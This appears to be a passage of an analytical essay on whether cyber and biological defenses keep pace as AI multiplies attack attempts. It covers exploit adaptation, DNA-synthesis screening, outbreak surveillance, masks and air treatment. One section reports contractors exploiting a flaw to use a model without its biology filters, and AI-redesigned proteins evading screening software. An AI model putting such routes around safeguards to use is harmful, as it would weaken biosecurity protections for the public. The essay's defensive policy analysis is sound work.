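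Tens of millions of systems were still unrepaired two days after the release, so quick installation of the fix can't be the main reason so few attacks succeeded. The attack was difficult because a server's memory layout depends on its version of PHP, its extensions and the website it runs. An attack that works on one server therefore usually fails on the next. If there were five million attempts and 24 successes, about one attempt in 200,000 worked. But that rate is not a stable value of p, because most attempts probably came from tools that had no chance against their targets, and about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded was labeled by its senders as harmless checking.

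AI could remove this difficulty. When Hacktron tested how long models take to adapt the attack to a new server, leading models did it in hours, and the open models it tried failed. If adapting takes six hours, one instance can prepare attacks on four kinds of server a day, and 10,000 instances can prepare 40,000. Many servers have identical setups, so each adapted attack might work on many of them. For now, an attacker seems to need a model that a company hosts and can monitor. Hacktron expects the gap between leading and open models to narrow. Once downloadable models can adapt such an attack, a two-day-old fix that tens of millions of systems haven't installed will offer much less protection than it did in October.

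Defenders also had measures that worked faster than installing the fix. Cloudflare added rules to block the known forms of the attack for all its customers, including those who pay nothing. This one change in its network protected a great many websites without relying on each owner to act in time. The rules don't fully replace a repair, though, because attackers can trigger the PHP2Shell fault in more than one way, with no fixed piece of text for a filter to look for.

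Other owners took their systems offline, as the UK's cybersecurity agency had advised for anything they couldn't fix immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia all did so. This blocks every attack but also locks out users, so few organizations could do it often. Keeping management pages off the public internet is less disruptive, and would probably have protected the firewalls.

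Less than a month later, PHP published another security release. It repaired 18 more numbered flaws, and PHP's developers warned that some were as dangerous as PHP2Shell, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. One of them had been public since October 23, and changing settings was the only protection until the fix arrived. Everyone who had updated in October had to update again. If AI is working through a limited stock of old flaws, later releases should repair fewer serious ones, and PHP's release notes over the next year or two will be a fairly good test of this.

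## Do biological defenses hold against more attempts?

An attack on software can run entirely on computers, so more AI instances can directly produce more attempts. A biological attack also needs people, materials and time in a laboratory. A thousand instances can advise a thousand people at once, but each person would still need a laboratory. The number of biological attempts should therefore increase more slowly than the number of instances, as long as laboratory work remains the bottleneck.

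### How far AI loosens the physical limit

If reading and planning take up 20% of a project and laboratory work the other 80%, an AI that made planning instantaneous would let the same team complete 1.25 times as many projects a year, and running more instances would add nothing. The evidence so far roughly fits this. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic, in its August risk report, estimated that language models had not yet sped up biotechnology much, mainly because of physical bottlenecks. That estimate apparently rests on an interview. The report also cites a study that measured an uplift of 1.42 times from 2025 models.

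thezvi worries less about a modest speed-up than about the possibility of AI letting people do things they previously couldn't do at all. There would then be more attempts, even if each project took as long as before, because more people would be capable of making them. There are some signs of this. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, although answering questions is easier than doing the work. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) it no longer gives that assurance for its current models.

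Before today's AI models existed, MIT biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt projected in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. As in Sotos's model, a hundred times as many capable people would mean roughly a hundred times the yearly risk, if each were as likely to act as before.

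Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to create new kinds of weapons, and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19. It puts the chance that the result is then released, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade for each group. The overall range that thezvi quotes from the report, one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, as it would be with about ten such groups.

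With a hundred groups and the same odds, the upper figure would rise from 2% to about 18% per decade. If AI also doubled each attempt's chance of success, the figure would be about 33%. These numbers are judgments rather than measurements, and thezvi thinks several are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

### What 133 million unfiltered exchanges reveal

For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not screen its contractors' traffic, which accidentally tested how often people ask an AI for the kind of help those classifiers are meant to block. About 50,000 contractors produced 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the AI, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened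 out even unsophisticated attackers.

In the later scan, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system, and most of the others came from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either peaceful or harmful ends, but nothing clearly concerning.

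Open requests for help with a weapon therefore seem to be rare. But even if the scan missed nothing, finding no such person among 50,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 50,000, which would be 6,000 people on a service with 100 million users. Contractors also may not represent other users, because they were at work, their conversations were mostly short, and they probably didn't know that the filters were off.

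The result is almost no evidence of how common real attacks are. *Clarifying DNA screening* cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate of 0.35 to 3.5 attempted bioterror attacks a year. If 3.5 people a year out of eight billion attempt one, the chance that a random group of 50,000 includes one of them in eleven months is about one in 50,000. If attempts had become a thousand times more common, that chance would still be only 2%, so Anthropic would almost certainly have found nothing in either case.

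A few contractors on the same platforms broke the rules by exploiting a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be trying to make a weapon, and would worry more that someone was copying the model.

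Determined users look different from someone who types an openly harmful request. Anthropic's misuse report describes five cases of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses. The users were working scientists, some in state-supported programs, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu research. Because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, the researcher had to use weaker ones, which mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

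None of these users announced a plan to hurt anyone. A scan like the one Anthropic ran on the contractors might have counted their conversations among the few ambiguous ones, or missed them. Some of these users probably also had a laboratory, which most contractors lack. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one of the five cases, the operator regained access within days. US intelligence agencies believe that several states maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs, as Anthropic noted when it revised Fable 5's biology safeguards. The contractor scan is therefore least informative about the people most able to overcome the physical limit.

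### What it costs to screen DNA orders

A biological attack needs materials, so defenders can intervene where people buy them. Researchers routinely order synthetic DNA from companies, and nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen depends on it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, describes a comparison in which none of more than 200 other points of intervention looked as promising as the sale of synthetic DNA.

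A supplier that screens DNA orders makes two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones, and a person or another program confirms that the customer is a genuine researcher. If the software flags an order, a specialist reviews the customer and the intended use before the company decides whether to make the DNA. The software is cheap, and some of it is free. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), human review of flagged or ambiguous orders is the expensive part and generally requires highly skilled staff.

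AI has started to reduce the cost of checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. To see how this affects the total cost, suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year from 10,000 customers, its software flags 1% of orders, and each flag takes a specialist an hour at $100.

| | Human customer checks | AI-assisted customer checks |
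|---|---|---|
| Checking 10,000 customers | $140,400 | $11,800 |
| Specialist review of 1,000 flagged orders | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $240,400 | $111,800 |
| Cost per order | $2.40 | $1.12 |

With AI-assisted checks, the specialists account for almost 90% of the cost. As with chatbots, this cost grows with total traffic rather than with the number of attackers, and nearly all flags are false alarms. If suppliers worldwide flagged 100,000 orders a year, including all 3.5 attempted attacks, only about one flag in 29,000 would be for an attempted attack.

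Suppliers can afford a dollar or two per order for screening, but they have a reason to skip it if their competitors aren't required to screen. Screening earns a supplier nothing, and a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. As DNA gets cheaper, the same $1.12 for screening also becomes a larger share of the price.

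### How many suppliers have to screen?

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. A group of leading suppliers has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. No reliable public figure seems to exist for the share of companies that screen today, but IFP judges it too low to stop a determined buyer. A 2025 study found that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Its methods were controversial, but several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

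Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, repeat the 2030 targets they helped set. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The table shows what different levels of screening coverage would achieve if 90% of the suppliers that screen recognize a dangerous order and an attacker picks one supplier at random.

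| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders stopped | Rise in attempts that this offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 45% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 72% | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 90% | 10 times |

Each additional supplier that screens adds more benefit than the last. IFP found a similar pattern in a more detailed model, where patchy screening achieved almost nothing and the benefit rose quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screened.

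If 80% of suppliers screen their orders, the protection is much weaker when an attacker knows which suppliers don't. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single lax supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP disagrees, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks a police investigation with every order. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

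The comparison with car theft supports the idea of deterrence, but each car theft adds to the total harm, so a city gains from every thief who gives up. A single successful attack may be enough to cause a pandemic, so the attackers who matter most are those who aren't deterred, such as a state program with little to fear from being reported to the police. It is also hard to keep secret which suppliers screen orders if rules tell honest buyers which suppliers to use.

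### What the law requires

The United States adopted a rule of that kind on November 5, 2026. It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarizes the duties. Suppliers must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorized. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

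The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening. It requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers, but doesn't guarantee funding for this work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the funds in time. Esvelt also supports the policy and expects it to greatly increase the workload of universities' biosafety officers. If screening fails to keep up with orders, a shortage of these officers seems a more likely cause than a shortage of computing power.

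Congress could extend the rules to every buyer. In January, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which would direct the Commerce Department to regulate suppliers. The heads of several leading AI companies called for mandatory screening in a June letter. By mid-November, however, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a related House bill. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress.

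The EU, the UK and New Zealand are considering their own screening rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American requirements may spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that adopted better screening software for this reason. It also cites a British analysis in which every £1 spent on mandatory screening would save £3.50 in pandemic damage, for a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply an annual cost of about £60 million, which is small for a national security measure.

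### When the screening software needs an update

Improving screening software is a fixed-cost defense, because one update applies to every order at the suppliers that install it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing software could recognize hazardous proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers worked with four DNA companies and used more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands went undetected. After the developers updated the software, it caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous, Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec. Nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked, since they existed only as computer predictions.

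The update is encouraging because defenders found the weakness themselves and fixed it for many users at once. But each new generation of design tools may require another update, and better software doesn't help at a supplier that doesn't screen. If 80% of suppliers screen, as in the table above, raising the share of dangerous orders they recognize from 90% to 97% would cut the share that gets through from 28% to about 22%. Getting the remaining suppliers to screen with the same software would instead cut it to 10%. This supports IFP's view that coverage is the more urgent problem.

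### Seeing an outbreak early

Even universal screening that recognized 97% of dangerous orders would offset only about a 33-fold rise in attempts. That would not be enough if the number of capable people grew from hundreds to tens of thousands, as Esvelt expects. He therefore treats screening and similar controls as a way to delay misuse while societies build systems that reliably detect new outbreaks and prevent nearly all infections. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 also quotes, calls screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

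Detecting an outbreak earlier takes more tests. Suppose health workers test a random sample of people with a test that detects any new infection. If a share f of the population is infected, about 3/f tests give a 95% chance of finding a case, according to the formula for at least one success with f in place of p. The next table applies this to a city of 10 million people in which infections double every three days.

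| Share infected at detection | Infected people by then | Tests needed per round | Extra warning compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300,000 | 20 days |

Detecting an outbreak ten days earlier takes ten times as many tests. Larger populations also require more tests. Finding an outbreak at 1,000 cases takes 30,000 tests per round in this city, but 300,000 in a country of 100 million. Testing pooled samples, such as sewage, can cover many people with one test, but pooling dilutes the signal from the first few cases.

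Surveillance scales well with the number of attacks, because a program that samples the population every week needs the same number of tests, and so costs the same, whether there are no attacks that year or ten. At an assumed $10 per test, weekly rounds of 30,000 would cost about $16 million a year for the city. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses, so even much heavier testing could be worth the money.

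False alarms increase with the amount of monitoring. If 100 sites each report daily and one in 1,000 reports is a false alarm, there would be about 37 false alarms a year, which specialists could investigate. Ten thousand sites would produce about ten a day, and officials might hesitate to act on a real alarm, losing some of the extra warning time.

### Vaccines, masks and clean air

Early warning helps only if people can act on it. A vaccine works against a disease no matter who released it, and the same vaccine can protect any number of people. But, as Sotos warned, each new disease may need its own vaccine, and factories have to produce doses for everyone. The COVID-19 rollout was the fastest in history, yet IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP expects new countermeasures to take years even if AI speeds up the research, because regulators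 have to approve them and people have to accept them.

Several outbreaks at once would make the wait for doses longer. If the world's factories need 18 months to make enough doses against one disease, they would need four and a half years for three, unless one dose could protect against more than one of them. Testing laboratories and hospital beds would also run short, because all the outbreaks would need them at once. Esvelt plans for attackers releasing many viruses at the same time. A defense that copes with one attack every ten years could fail against as few as three in the same month.

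Protective equipment works better against simultaneous outbreaks because a good mask works against any airborne germ. If two diseases spread through the same city, its residents don't need twice as many masks. Outbreaks in different regions do draw on the same supplies, but demand stops growing once everyone who needs protection has it. Reusable masks also reduce the number needed. If 50 million workers keep food, power, water and hospitals going, giving each a new disposable mask every day for 90 days would take 4.5 billion masks. Giving them reusable ones would take 50 million, plus replacement filters, and the masks could be used again in the next outbreak.

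Air treatment, such as filtration or germ-killing ultraviolet light, needs no warning if it is already running. Its cost depends on the number and size of the buildings that have it, so it doesn't rise with the number of attempts or diseases.

These physical defenses can also limit how far a disease spreads after a successful attack. An outbreak can keep growing if R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases per initial case, counting the initial case. Suppose a disease has an R of 3, and masks and air treatment each halve transmission. Together they reduce R to 0.75, so each initial case leads to an average of four cases in total. Ten times as many attacks would then cause roughly ten times as much illness, rather than creating ten times as many chances for a pandemic to start.

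That result depends on using the defenses almost everywhere. If 40% of transmission happens in homes without masks or air treatment, R falls only to 3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 1.65, and the outbreak keeps growing. A more contagious disease, with an R of 10, would require cutting transmission by more than 90%. Esvelt's goal of preventing nearly all infections is therefore less extreme than it sounds. Most of the spending would have to come before an attack, because nobody can refit millions of buildings in the few weeks of warning that surveillance might provide.
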